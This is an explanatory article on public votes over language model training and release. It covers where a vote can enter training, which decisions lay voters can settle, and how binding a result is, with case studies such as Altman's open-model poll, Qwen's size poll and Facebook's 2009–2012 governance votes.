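# Public votes on language model training: from the ballot to the model update

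## How a language model is updated and where a vote can enter

In a public vote on a language model update, people outside the company that makes the model choose how a later version should behave or which model the company should build next, and their choices are counted. Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. When developers train these models, they decide much about how the models behave, including whether they discuss a dangerous drug dose, how they treat a disputed political claim, and how much they flatter users. Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, have sought the public's views on such questions, mostly through experiments and pilot studies.

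How much a vote can change depends on where it enters the process of making a model. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned and determine how it turns an input into an answer. Here, a model update means a new version of a deployed model, with different weights, produced by further training. A developer can also change a chatbot's answers without changing its weights, by rewriting the instructions that accompany each conversation. Users can't easily tell the two kinds of change apart because they see only that the answers are different.

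### Training the weights

Pretraining comes first and costs the most. The developer gathers an enormous body of text. A training program has the model predict each next word or word fragment in that text and adjusts the model's weights to make the correct continuation more likely. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can continue a text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or refuse requests.

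The public has little to decide during pretraining. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of what blockchain technology and AI can do for each other, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) think it is probably infeasible to collect meaningful input on so much raw text. They also class low-level design choices, such as how many layers a model has, as technical matters unsuited to community control. They see more value in public input at later stages such as fine-tuning, the further training that shapes how a model answers. This is convenient for anyone planning a vote, because a developer can usually change how an existing model behaves by redoing these later stages without repeating the pretraining.

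Fine-tuning often begins with example responses. Somebody has to decide what a good response is, and people or another model write good responses to a range of prompts. The training program then adjusts the weights until the model tends to produce similar responses. The computing may take hours or days, and writing and checking the examples takes longer.

Many qualities are easier to recognise than to demonstrate, so developers also collect preference data, records of which of several answers a person or a model judged better. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked internal documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. According to a summary of that reporting in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, the reviewers score answers from 1 to 7 and explain what is right or wrong with each.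 One reviewer earned more than $50 an hour and described guidelines that changed often and were sometimes hard to reconcile. At $50 an hour, ten thousand judgments of five minutes each would cost about $42,000 in pay, a small amount compared with the cost of pretraining. Unlike voters, these reviewers apply the developer's criteria, and whoever writes the criteria has far more influence than any single reviewer.

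Preference data usually reach the model through a reward model, a second model that learns to give each answer a score. In the standard method, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the probability that the rater picks A is 73%, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the raters' choices.

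Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to update the model. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that entered this stage. In the idealised calculation, the odds of giving A rather than B are multiplied by e^((a − b)/β), where a and b are the scores of A and B, and β is the weight on the penalty. With a gap of 1 and a β of 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. Real training stops short of this ideal, but a 73 to 27 split among raters can still produce a model that gives the majority's answer almost every time. Anyone who trains on public opinion and wants the minority's view to remain in the model's answers has to ask for that explicitly.

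Feedback can come from a model as well as from human raters. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic uses, a model judges answers against a written list of principles, and those judgments guide the training. A sentence in the list can then affect the weights without anyone rating answers by hand, which is one reason such documents are a natural thing to vote on.

### Written rules, system prompts and release

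A behaviour specification is a document that sets out how a model should behave. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as a description of intended behaviour, written mainly for human readers, that leaves out the details of training. The Model Spec contains hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses building on the model can override, and defaults, which they can. This distinction matters for public votes because a vote that changes a default changes only how the model behaves when nobody asks for something else.

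Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI usually writes the document to be zero to three months ahead of its current models, so a new rule describes what the company intends to train towards, and existing models may not yet follow it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. The company said this public input informed "some modifications" to the text, which it did not list, and acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

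The system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer places before the user's words in every conversation, is much easier to change. An engineer can rewrite it in minutes, and restore the old one just as fast, without altering the model's weights. Votes can also shape these instructions. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models*, members of a community propose principles and vote on them, and a principle passes only if it has high support in every opinion group that the voting patterns reveal. The resulting constitution guides the model's answers without any training. The vote takes effect quickly, but it doesn't change how the same model behaves in products that lack the added instructions.

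Release and retirement also leave the weights unchanged. Before a release, the developer tests the model and decides whether the results are good enough. Allen and colleagues think community input could be valuable in choosing which tests to run and what thresholds to set, though they expect the technical content to limit how much control is practical. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024) suggested public "red lines" for release and, after release, juries to decide on a proportionate response to serious incidents. Retirement, when the developer stops offering a model, takes little computing, but people who rely on the old version have to switch to another, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies.

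Developers seldom publish what single stages cost, so the entries below are rough orders of magnitude for a large commercial model.

| Change | Does it alter the model's weights? | Time and effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes, it builds them from scratch | Weeks to months on thousands of chips; tens to hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | Yes | Hours to days of computing; often weeks to write and check examples |
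| Preference data and reward model | Not by itself; the reward model has its own weights | Days to weeks of rating; hours to days of computing |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Days to weeks of computing, plus repeated testing |
| Behaviour specification | No, until the developer trains on the new text | Hours to draft; weeks or months to agree |
| System prompt | No | Minutes to edit; hours or days to test |
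| Release or retirement | No | Weeks of testing before release; months of notice before retirement |

### The chain from question to behaviour

A vote meant to change a model's weights must go through eight steps before users see its result in a conversation, and it can fail at any of them.

1. Question: the developer chooses what to ask, and loose wording can produce a winner that no later test could check.
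2. Votes: people cast their ballots, and a small organised group, or one person with many accounts, can swamp a thin turnout.
3. Result: an aggregation rule turns the ballots into one outcome, and another defensible rule might have turned the same ballots into a different one.
4. Developer's decision: the developer accepts the result or overrides it, and without a prior commitment it can drop an inconvenient result at little cost.
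5. Written rule: staff put the result into the language of the specification, where one added exception can undo it in the cases that voters cared about.
6. Training data: raters, writers or another model turn the rule into examples and scores, and may read it differently from the people who voted.
7. Trained model: the weights change, but the new behaviour may appear only on prompts that resemble the training examples.
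8. Deployed behaviour: users meet the model inside a product, where a system prompt, a filter or the next update can cancel what the training achieved.

The steps from a written rule to a model's behavior are unreliable even when the developer sincerely tries to follow the rule. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from its specification, the Model Spec: training may not yet reflect the current text, training sometimes accidentally teaches the wrong thing, no training covers every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong ones elsewhere. Interpreting the rule is also difficult. In its collective alignment study, OpenAI had a model apply the Model Spec to answers that members of the public had ranked, and acknowledged that the choice of model would bias the interpretation.

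Outsiders can see some of these links much better than others. A developer can publish the question, the count, its decision and the new rule, and anyone with access to the finished model can test how it behaves. The training data and the details of the training run usually stay inside the company. If the new model's behavior doesn't reflect the vote, outsiders can often detect that but still not know whether the developer tried and failed or never tried.

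### Votes, surveys, deliberations and ratings

In a vote, an electorate chooses among stated options and the count determines the winner. The vote is binding if the developer has committed in advance to carry out the result, and advisory if the developer may set it aside. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ran a small advisory vote in February 2025, when he asked on the social network X whether the company's next open-source project should be a small model at the level of its o3-mini or the best model that would fit on a phone. The o3-mini option was ahead with about twelve hours left, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman all but announces return to open source* (2025). Anyone with an account who saw the post could vote, and the question was which model to build rather than how it should behave.

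A survey measures opinion. The researcher chooses respondents to resemble a population, and nobody expects the most popular answer to take effect. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites polling in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could catch up. This result is useful evidence of what people want, and a well-drawn sample may represent the public better than an open poll on X, but the respondents were not deciding whether a pause would happen.

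Deliberation gives people time and information before they reach a view. One Project's *How to Make AI*, which advocates this method, describes a citizens' assembly in which a cross-section of the public, drawn by lottery, hears experts, works with trained facilitators and then sets binding goals. The Collective Intelligence Project contrasts such an assembly with a national vote, which scales easily but conveys much less about what people think. Some designs combine deliberation and voting, such as a platform proposed by a team at Penn State, where users discuss a model's behaviour with one another and with developers before voting on proposed changes.

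Product ratings are the easiest kind of feedback to mistake for votes, because they also come from crowds and produce numbers. On Design Arena, which Alibaba Cloud describes as a crowdsourced benchmark for AI-generated design, many people compare outputs to produce a ranking of models, but nobody asks them what a developer should do next. Looser kinds of feedback are even weaker evidence of a vote. In its description of the Qwen3.6-27B model, which Mirai reproduces alongside its own compressed version, Alibaba describes the Qwen3.6 release as "built on direct feedback from the community", without identifying a ballot or a count in that phrase. More than 100 developers upvoted a request on the code-sharing site GitHub about the weights of WAN 2.5, an Alibaba video model, but *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) found in April that the weights had still not appeared. The upvotes were closer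 to a petition than a vote, because the request did not come from Alibaba.

### How far developers have adopted public votes

Alignment is the work of fitting a model's behaviour to human values. In the August 2026 version of their survey, Allen and colleagues write, "Community governance for AI alignment has been explored but not put into practice." They point to the difficulty of combining the values of very different people and to AI companies' lack of a strong incentive to give up control. Their governance chapter reviews published work, not companies' internal practices, so it could miss a company that has adopted community governance without announcing it.

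However, the Collective Intelligence Project wrote in March 2024 that Anthropic had based its newest Claude on a constitution from their joint public-input project, Collective Constitutional AI. This is the organisation's own claim, and Allen and colleagues, discussing the project two years later, treat the project as an experiment. Even if the claim is right, it describes a single use of public input, whereas a standing vote would have to recur with each update. A brief search in October 2026 found no developer that had introduced a standing vote since the survey appeared, but it could easily have missed a small scheme.

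Much of the current argument for public control is about larger decisions than how a model answers. Austin objects that executives and officials are settling the rules for AI in private meetings, without a transparent process or a public vote. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes that a citizens' assembly decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. The assembly would be representative of humanity and independent of companies and governments.

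## Choosing a decision that a vote can settle

A developer that wants to hold a vote must first find a decision that voters can judge, its staff can carry out and outsiders can later check. Many training decisions fail at least one of these tests. Very few adults can judge how many layers a network should have, for example, though most can judge whether a chatbot should mention alcohol when somebody asks about a painkiller.

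Three works classify these decisions, and they differ on how many should belong to the public. Allen and colleagues think the case for public input is strongest in alignment, because choosing a model's values means deciding what ought to happen, and people with different interests need a say in that. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want public input at every stage, from the choice to build a system to its behaviour in use. They match most stages to a known problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Their paper is conceptual, and they did not test any of the methods on a real model or with real voters. *Collective Governance for AI*, edited by Nathan Schneider for the Metagov community, treats voting as one tool among many, alongside unions, cooperatives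 and lawsuits. Its contributors reject the idea that only very large companies can make and control AI, so many of their proposals would have communities run their own systems instead of voting on somebody else's.

### Building, data and labels

Bachmann and colleagues begin with whether anyone should build the system at all, a question that Allen and colleagues leave aside because they start from training. Lay people can answer this question. A parent who doesn't know how a neural network learns can still have a view on whether a school should use one to mark essays, and may think that no AI should do it. But nobody knows before development how the system will behave, which makes a plain yes-or-no vote difficult. Bachmann and colleagues therefore concentrate on conditional approval, in which voters set requirements that the finished system has to meet. Their example is a filter for job applications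 that people accept only if tests show little bias.

Bachmann and colleagues would require separate approval for each use, which works better for a single-purpose tool than for a general chatbot with thousands of uses. A realistic vote on a model update would settle the smaller question of whether to add one capability, such as a memory of past conversations, or whether to replace the current model at all.

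Bachmann and colleagues partly answer the objection that pretraining uses too much text for public input. A developer could sort the documents into types, ask each voter what share each type should have, and combine the replies into one target mixture. Voters could also mark types to exclude. This deals with the volume, but people mostly care about a mixture for its effects, which even specialists predict poorly. A voter who wants better answers about West Africa cannot know whether tripling the share of West African news would produce them.

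A vote is better suited to deciding whether developers may use a kind of data than how much of it they should use. Whether a developer may train on private conversations, for example, is a question about privacy, and users understand what they would be giving up. Bachmann and colleagues want the people whose data a developer collects to decide such questions together, in addition to each person's right to refuse. Metagov would rather have the data held by cooperatives and trusts that can set terms for its use. It also asks for training data that outsiders can audit, and gives the Swiss model Apertus as an example. Without some audit of this kind, nobody could confirm that a developer had respected a vote on data.

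Labelling already involves a kind of voting, since developers commonly take the majority's answer when several annotators judge the same item. If 60 of 100 annotators find a joke insulting, a "hard" label records it as insulting, while a "soft" label records 60% and so preserves the disagreement. Bachmann and colleagues think soft labels suit subjective matters, where the minority has not made a mistake. The public can usefully decide which matters count as subjective, what the categories should be and who does the labelling. Allen and colleagues observe that the values in human feedback are often implicit, which makes them hard to control or even state. A vote on who gives the feedback would make at least one of those implicit choices explicit.

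### Architecture and training objectives

The works disagree most over architecture, the internal design of the network. Allen and colleagues would keep its details off the ballot. Bachmann and colleagues accept that the details are too specialised for most people, but point out that the design affects energy use and how far anyone can explain the system's outputs. They also warn that developers can easily cite technical requirements as a reason to disregard public opinion altogether.

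They suggest two ways to prevent this. Staff could remove the designs that cannot do the job and let voters choose among the rest, or voters could have only the power to block designs. Under one such rule, the proportional veto core, a group slightly larger than a quarter of the electorate can block one of four designs if all its members rank that design last. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since neither proposes asking the public about layer counts. Most of what the public would care about in a language model's architecture is size, speed, energy use and cost, and a developer can put those on the ballot without mentioning the architecture.

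The same translation helps with the training objective, the quantity that training is meant to increase. Suppose a developer scores answers as w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × caution. No voter can say whether w should be 0.6 or 0.7, and the same value would produce different behaviour with a different reward model, but voters can compare the results. Out of 1,000 medical questions, of which 10 are dangerous to answer, a model trained with one value of w might refuse all 10 along with 90 harmless ones, and a model trained with another might refuse 7 along with 20 harmless ones. The public can choose between those outcomes, and the engineers can then look for the w that comes closest to the chosen one.

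### Default behaviour

A model's default behaviour is the best subject for a public vote. The options are easy to show as sample answers, anyone with access to the finished model can check the result, and a developer can usually change a default by fine-tuning. Allen and colleagues and Bachmann and colleagues both hold that such decisions need the views of people who disagree. Bachmann and colleagues treat writing a constitution as an election with several winners, in which the candidates are principles and the winning principles become the text.

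Voters also bring knowledge that developers lack. The Collective Intelligence Project describes a group of people returning to society after long prison terms who wrote a constitution for their own model. They knew that therapists employed by parole departments can pass conversations on to parole agents, so the standard advice to talk to a therapist can put someone in their position at risk. Their constitution tells the model to prioritize contacting a lawyer over contacting a parole officer.

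The example also shows when to avoid a general vote. Advice that protects someone on parole would puzzle most other users, and the public would probably vote against it. Metagov favours letting users choose among worldviews and moderation practices, and Allen and colleagues think that different communities could govern their own variants of a shared open model. If a setting can satisfy both sides, a vote needlessly makes one side lose. A general vote is more useful for choosing the default settings and the rules that users cannot turn off.

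### Thresholds, size and release

An evaluation threshold is a test result that a model must reach before release. Bachmann and colleagues would give the public more control over these thresholds than Allen and colleagues think practical. Bachmann and colleagues want the public to set binding thresholds at the start of development and, if the results are ambiguous, to decide at the end whether the model has met them. For votes on numbers, they recommend rules based on the median, because extreme answers hardly move it. Suppose five voters would accept error rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% in a model's answers about medicine doses. The median is 1% and the mean is 1.7%. If the last voter exaggerates and writes 50%, the mean rises to 10.7% but the median stays at 1%.

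To choose a sensible threshold, voters still need facts such as the current model's error rate and how much testing a stricter threshold would require. For example, a tester needs about 3,000 answers without an error to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.1%. Choosing both the tests and the thresholds on one ballot is harder. Bachmann and colleagues know of no earlier work on combining these choices, so a developer would do better to hold a separate vote on each.

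Model size is a technical choice, but users can judge it because they know what hardware they own. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, lists one Chinese model with 27 billion weights as a 55.6 GB download, or 16.8 GB compressed, and a model with 397 billion weights as 807 GB. A person with a good laptop can use the compressed file but not the largest model. Voters can't see how much each size costs to train, or how much less capable the smaller model is.

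Deciding whether to release a model involves both a factual question and a judgment. Specialists should test whether the model could help someone build a weapon, because a vote can't make a dangerous model safe. Once the model has passed its tests, the public can reasonably vote on whether to publish its weights, which would help outside researchers but also people with bad intentions.

The table grades each decision for a company that makes a general chatbot, with a question that lay voters could answer.

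| Decision | Fit for a lay vote | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build | Good for one use, poor for a general model | Should the assistant remember past conversations? |
| Data | Good on permission, poor on proportions | May we train on chats that users have deleted? |
| Labelling | Fair | Should nurses or patients rate answers about pain? |
| Architecture | Poor | Would you accept slower answers that use half the energy? |
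| Training objective | Fair, if the ballot shows outcomes | Which of these two patterns of refusal do you prefer? |
| Default behaviour | Good | Should the assistant correct spelling without being asked? |
| Evaluation thresholds | Fair, with facts supplied | What error rate on medicine doses is too high for release? |
| Model size | Good among people who will run the model | Which of these sizes would you run on your own machine? |
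| Release | Fair, after safety tests | Should we publish the weights or offer the model online only? |

### Altman's poll on an open model

Developers have held two polls on what to build or release, and in both cases it is hard to tell whether the vote made a difference. In Sam Altman's poll of February 2025, an o3-mini-level model that would still need a graphics processor beat a phone-sized model by roughly 54% to 46%.

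In August 2025 OpenAI released two models with open weights, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. A user in a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces says the larger model has 117 billion weights, with 5.1 billion active at a time, and the smaller has 21 billion, with 3.6 billion active. OpenAI reported that the smaller model scored close to o3-mini on common tests, and the larger one close to o3-mini's successor, o4-mini. OpenAI therefore delivered the ability the majority had asked for and somewhat more.

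It also partly satisfied the losing option. Altman said the smaller model runs on a phone, although OpenAI's guidance called for 16 GB of memory, more than most phones have. At four bits per weight, the model's 21 billion weights alone take up 10.5 GB. A supporter of the phone option could fairly object that this was a laptop model. Still, if the phone option had won, OpenAI could have presented the same pair of models as its answer.

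The release came six months after the poll, which was long enough for the result to affect training. But the question assumed that an open project was coming, so the poll could have settled at most its size. There were also commercial reasons to aim for o3-mini's level or above, since a weaker model would have attracted little attention by August. In his post, Altman gave no release date and did not promise to follow the majority, and the respondents were self-selected.

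### The Qwen poll

On 3 April 2026, according to the timestamp in the post's address, Alibaba Qwen researcher Chujie Zheng asked X users which sizes of the coming Qwen3.6 they wanted. Two users in the Hacker News discussion linked to the poll and pointed out that Zheng had left out the 397-billion-parameter size, the largest in the previous family. One reported that plenty of people took the omission as a sign that Alibaba might not release that size, and the other thought the poll was probably meant to drive engagement. Neither user gave the full list of options or the totals. Another user remembered the 27-billion size as by far the most popular choice, but gave no figures.

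Alibaba released a different size first, publishing Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in mid-April. That model has 35 billion weights and uses 3 billion at a time. The user who remembered the 27-billion size winning wondered why Qwen had ignored the result. In the announcement, Alibaba Cloud promised more open models but didn't mention the poll. The 27-billion model followed on 22 April, 19 days after Zheng's post. Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3.6-27B*, called this "the scale the community has been asking for most" but didn't mention the poll either. In July, Qwen's collection on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish model weights, still held only those two sizes, and users there had been asking when a 122-billion version would arrive.

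Nineteen days was too short for Qwen to create the 27-billion model in response to the poll, unless it could start from a model it had already pretrained. There are signs that it could. In Hugging Face's *Architectural Comparison*, a user found that the 35-billion versions of Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 had the same number of layers and the same internal dimensions, and asked whether the new one was just the old one with more fine-tuning. Qwen3.5 had come out only in February, according to the model card reproduced in Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-MTP-GGUF*. The matching design suggests that Qwen had settled the sizes before anyone voted, though it does not rule out fresh pretraining.

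The poll could therefore have influenced only which of the available models Alibaba opened to the public, and in what order. If the 27-billion size did win, the order of release is evidence against a strong influence. The poll may still have helped persuade Alibaba to open that model or to release it sooner. Alibaba's phrase about what the community wanted fits this explanation, but it would fit equally well if Alibaba had always planned to release both models and was pleased that its users agreed.

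### Telling influence from coincidence

A match between a poll's result and the product is weak evidence that the poll mattered. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer will follow a two-way poll and an 80% chance that it will keep to its existing plan, which has a 50% chance of matching the winning option. A match should then raise the observer's estimate that the developer followed the poll only from 20% to 33%. If the existing plan would satisfy both sides, a match is certain either way, and the estimate should stay at 20%. The gpt-oss release is close to this second case.

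Dated documents would be far more informative. A training plan or an order for computing time from before the poll would show what the developer intended, and a later version would show whether that changed. Minutes in which staff gave the poll as their reason would be stronger evidence still. Developers seldom publish these documents, but a developer could prepare evidence with little effort. Before voting opens, it could write down what it would do without a vote and publish a cryptographic hash of the text, a short code that doesn't reveal the contents but makes any later change detectable. It could then release the text after the count.

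If the sealed plan named the losing option and the developer built the winner, the vote changed the outcome. If the plan named the winner, the public agreed with the developer, and nobody learns whether the developer would have followed a vote against its plan. A developer that published several such plans over the years would give observers a record to judge.

### Writing a question that a model can answer

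Good wording and timing can prevent many of these doubts. For a vote on a default, a developer could proceed as follows.

1. **Write the options with the people who would have to deliver them.** Bachmann and colleagues suggest limiting a vote on architecture to designs that can do the task, and the same filter suits other questions. The staff who would do the work confirm that each option fits the budget and the schedule. The developer also publishes the options it removed and why, so that voters don't have to guess as they did about the largest Qwen model. Keeping the current behaviour should normally be one of the choices.
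2. **Close the vote before the training plan is final.** For a release on 1 July, testing might start in early June, reinforcement learning might fill May, and writers might need the six weeks from mid-March for the example answers. Staff would want the first half of March to agree the rule, so voting should end by about 1 March. A vote on size has to come before pretraining, perhaps a year earlier.
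3. **Print the limits on the ballot.** Bachmann and colleagues note that a system's task usually imposes hard constraints that the people stating preferences may not know about. Legal duties and fixed safety rules belong beside the options, where voters can read them before they choose. A limit that first appears after the count will look like an excuse.
4. **Name the model version and the product.** Altman asked about "our next open source project", which left OpenAI free to decide later what counted as that project. A named version gives testers something definite to examine and gives the promise a date.

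Many drafts fail because they ask about an attitude. "Should the assistant be more careful with medical questions?" will attract a large majority for yes, and the developer could then add a warning, refuse more often or ask for the user's age, and claim success each time. A testable version, for an imaginary Assistant 5, picks out one situation:

"An adult asks for the maximum daily dose of a non-prescription medicine, and nothing in the conversation suggests a risk of self-harm. What should Assistant 5 do by default in the chat app?"

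- A. Give the dose on the package leaflet and nothing else.
- B. Give that dose and one sentence on the main risk, as Assistant 4 does now.
- C. Ask about age, weight and other medicines before giving a dose.
- D. Give no dose and suggest asking a pharmacist.

"Voting closes on 1 March 2027. We will finalize the training plan on 15 March and expect to release Assistant 5 on 1 July. Our rules on self-harm and the law on medical advice still apply under every option. Businesses that use the model in their own products may choose a different setting."

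A vote on the narrower question settles less, and a developer might need a dozen such questions to cover medicine. But a stranger can read an answer from Assistant 5 and say which option it follows. The developer can check this before the vote by giving several people outside the project the same fifty sample answers and asking them to mark each one A, B, C or D. If they often disagree, the options need to be rewritten.

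## Deciding in advance how far the result binds

In the imaginary ballot on medicine doses, voters learn when Assistant 5 is due and which rules apply whatever they choose, but not whether the developer has to carry out the winning option. Suppose 58% choose option A, which gives only the dose on the package leaflet, while the developer prefers option B, which adds a sentence on the main risk. If the developer has promised nothing, it can train on B anyway and treat the vote as feedback. It should decide how far the result binds before voting opens, because once it has seen the count, it knows which promises would require it to give up little.

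### Five degrees of commitment

In an advisory vote, the developer keeps nearly all its control, and voters can demand only that it count the ballots honestly and publish the total. Publication still puts some pressure on the developer, since anyone can point to a gap between the count and the finished model. OpenAI kept this control when its staff reviewed the public's proposals for the Model Spec and decided which to adopt.

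The developer gives up a little more control if it also commits to responding publicly. It still decides whether to follow the result, but it must announce and explain its decision by a fixed date. Voters can then demand a reason specific enough to check. If the developer claims that option A is unsafe, for instance, they can ask for the test results.

A developer can also make a vote binding only if turnout reaches a set threshold. Before voting starts, voters can demand to know exactly how many ballots are needed, and they can demand the winning option if they reach that number. If they fall short, the result is advisory and the developer decides, so a threshold too high to reach doesn't commit the developer to anything.

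With a limited override, the developer can refuse the result only on grounds that it listed before the vote. If option A wins, voters can demand that the developer either adopt it or prove that one of those grounds applies. Refusing A just because it prefers B would break the developer's promise, though it would be acceptable if the vote were advisory.

If a developer allows itself no override, voters can demand the option they chose even if the developer has come to think it is a mistake. In practice some limits remain, because staff cannot train a behaviour they don't know how to produce, and a promise to voters does not make an unlawful product lawful.

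These degrees can be combined. A developer might require 50,000 ballots and also keep an override for conflicts with the law.

### The Democracy Levels

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) sets out a scale, from L0 to L5, for how much of a decision an organisation has handed over. The scale is inspired by the levels of automation for self-driving cars. At each level above L0, one more of five roles passes from the organisation to a democratic process. The roles are informing a decision, specifying it, making it binding, initiating the process, and governing the whole arrangement. The paper's examples are mostly deliberations among a representative sample, but its definition includes elections, so the scale also fits a ballot.

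| Level | Role that passes to the public | The dose vote at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Staff choose the default and nobody votes. |
| L1 | Informing | The developer decides to hold a vote. Staff consider the 58% for A and write whatever rule they think best. |
| L2 | Specifying | Voters choose among finished rules. The text of A takes effect unless the developer amends or vetoes it under a process or criteria fixed beforehand. |
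| L3 | Binding | The text of A takes effect unless a pre-established process finds it infeasible, for technical or legal reasons. |
| L4 | Initiating | A binding vote on medical defaults opens automatically whenever a new Assistant is due. |
| L5 | Metagovernance | Democratic bodies that check one another decide when to hold votes and how to change the voting rules. |

Both kinds of advisory vote count as L1, because a duty to explain a decision does not transfer any power over it. A vote with a turnout threshold and no override works as L3 if enough people take part and as L1 if they don't.

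L2 and L3 differ in the reasons a developer may give for refusing a result. At L2 it could write "serious harm to our reputation" into its criteria and later refuse option A on that ground, while at L3 it could refuse only what is infeasible. With language models, feasibility is a matter of degree, since a training run might produce option A in 85% of test conversations and option B in the rest. A developer that promised L3 would have to say beforehand what success rate was good enough.

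At L2 and above, the winning text must also be ready to use. Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic's experiment with public principles, at L1 because staff removed duplicates and slightly reworded the principles before training. If Anthropic had set its criteria for these edits in advance, the experiment could have reached L2. Ovadya and colleagues report that one clause from the experiment was used to train a deployed model, much less than the Collective Intelligence Project claimed.

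One organisation can work at several levels at once. Meta's Oversight Board regularly makes binding decisions on whether individual posts stay up (L4), but its opinions on Meta's wider policies are only advice (L1). A model developer might be tempted to divide decisions similarly, holding binding votes on narrow defaults and consulting on everything else.

A high level does not make a process good. The Oversight Board, for example, was never meant to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a developer that moves up too soon may bind itself to a badly made decision. They recommend that it first check that voters are informed and representative and that the process can withstand manipulation.

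### Facebook's user votes

Facebook made a conditional promise of this kind in 2009, and its users tested it three times. In February, the company adopted new terms of service that claimed some ownership of users' content, even after they deleted their profiles. It announced the change only on a company blog and restored the old terms after an outcry, as Ramasastry recounts in *The Failure of Facebook's Voter Experiment* (2009).

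On 26 February Facebook (2009) published drafts of two new governing documents and promised a vote on them. The result would be binding if more than 30% of active registered users took part. Users could also vote on later policy changes if enough of them commented, but the company would still decide on product launches and their timing itself. In Facebook's announcement, Simon Davies of Privacy International applauded the plan but warned that "the devil will be in the detail".

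The first vote, in April, needed about 60 million ballots, because Facebook had about 200 million users. Ortutay's *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall* (2009) reported that more than 600,000 people voted and nearly three-quarters of them favoured the new documents. Facebook adopted the documents anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reported that the company would ignore the threshold this time and treat the result as valid. Facebook's general counsel, Ted Ullyot, said the company would consider a lower threshold for future votes.

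Three years later the threshold was still 30%. On 1 June 2012, Elliot Schrage, a Facebook vice president, announced a second vote, on changes to the terms of service and the policy on personal data. His post *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) gave Facebook's size as more than 900 million users, so the vote needed at least 270 million ballots. Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* used an older count of 845 million monthly users and put the requirement at 253.5 million. The difference of 16.5 million ballots is reason enough to print the required number on the ballot.

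This time users voted against Facebook's proposal by 297,883 to about 45,000, but Facebook adopted it within days. In a statement reproduced in Benton's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*, the company cited the 30% condition and added that it had "considered a number of factors".

In November Facebook proposed to end the votes. Consumer Watchdog noted that Facebook's terms provided for a vote when more than 7,000 users posted substantive comments on a change. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (2012), Schrage argued that this rule rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. His objection had some merit because, with a billion users, comments from roughly one in 143,000 could force a global vote, but Facebook could have raised the threshold instead. eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* observed that growth had made the comment threshold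 too easy to meet and the turnout threshold harder to meet.

Users voted on the proposal in December, under the old rules. Facebook emailed more than a billion people about it, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*, and 668,872 voted. Of these, 589,141 voted to keep the existing policies, including the right to vote, according to the auditor's count in *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012). Facebook adopted its changes on 11 December and ended the voting system.

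| Vote | Users | Ballots needed | Ballots cast | Turnout | Voters' choice | Facebook's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | 60 million | about 640,000 | 0.32% | 74% for the new documents | Adopted the new documents |
| June 2012 | 900 million | 270 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% for the old policies | Adopted the new policies |
| December 2012 | 1.01 billion | 303 million | 668,872 | 0.07% | 88% for the old policies | Adopted the new policies |

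After every vote, Facebook did what it had already proposed. It waived the threshold when voters agreed with it and relied on the threshold when they disagreed. The rules allowed this, since Facebook could follow or ignore an advisory result. According to IT Pro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, researchers had called the exercise "democracy theatre" as early as April 2009. That may be too harsh on the process as a whole, because Facebook did revise its drafts in response to comments, including in December 2012.

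Neither vote came close to the threshold. About as many people voted in December 2012 as in April 2009, but the number required had grown fivefold, to 300 million. Turnout in December would have had to be about 450 times higher to reach it. Engadget's *Facebook asks users to vote on future of voting system* (2012) pointed out that 300 million was more than twice the number of ballots cast in that year's US presidential election.

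Engadget also described the requirement as 300 million negative votes, but Facebook's rule counted ballots on both sides. This gave the company's supporters a reason not to vote. Suppose 290 million people had voted to keep the old policies and 20 million had voted for the new ones. Turnout would have reached 310 million, and the old policies would have stayed in place. If the 20 million had not voted, turnout would have been 290 million, and Facebook could have adopted the new policies. A developer can avoid this by requiring a minimum number of votes for the winning option instead of a minimum turnout, so that opponents can't defeat an option by abstaining.

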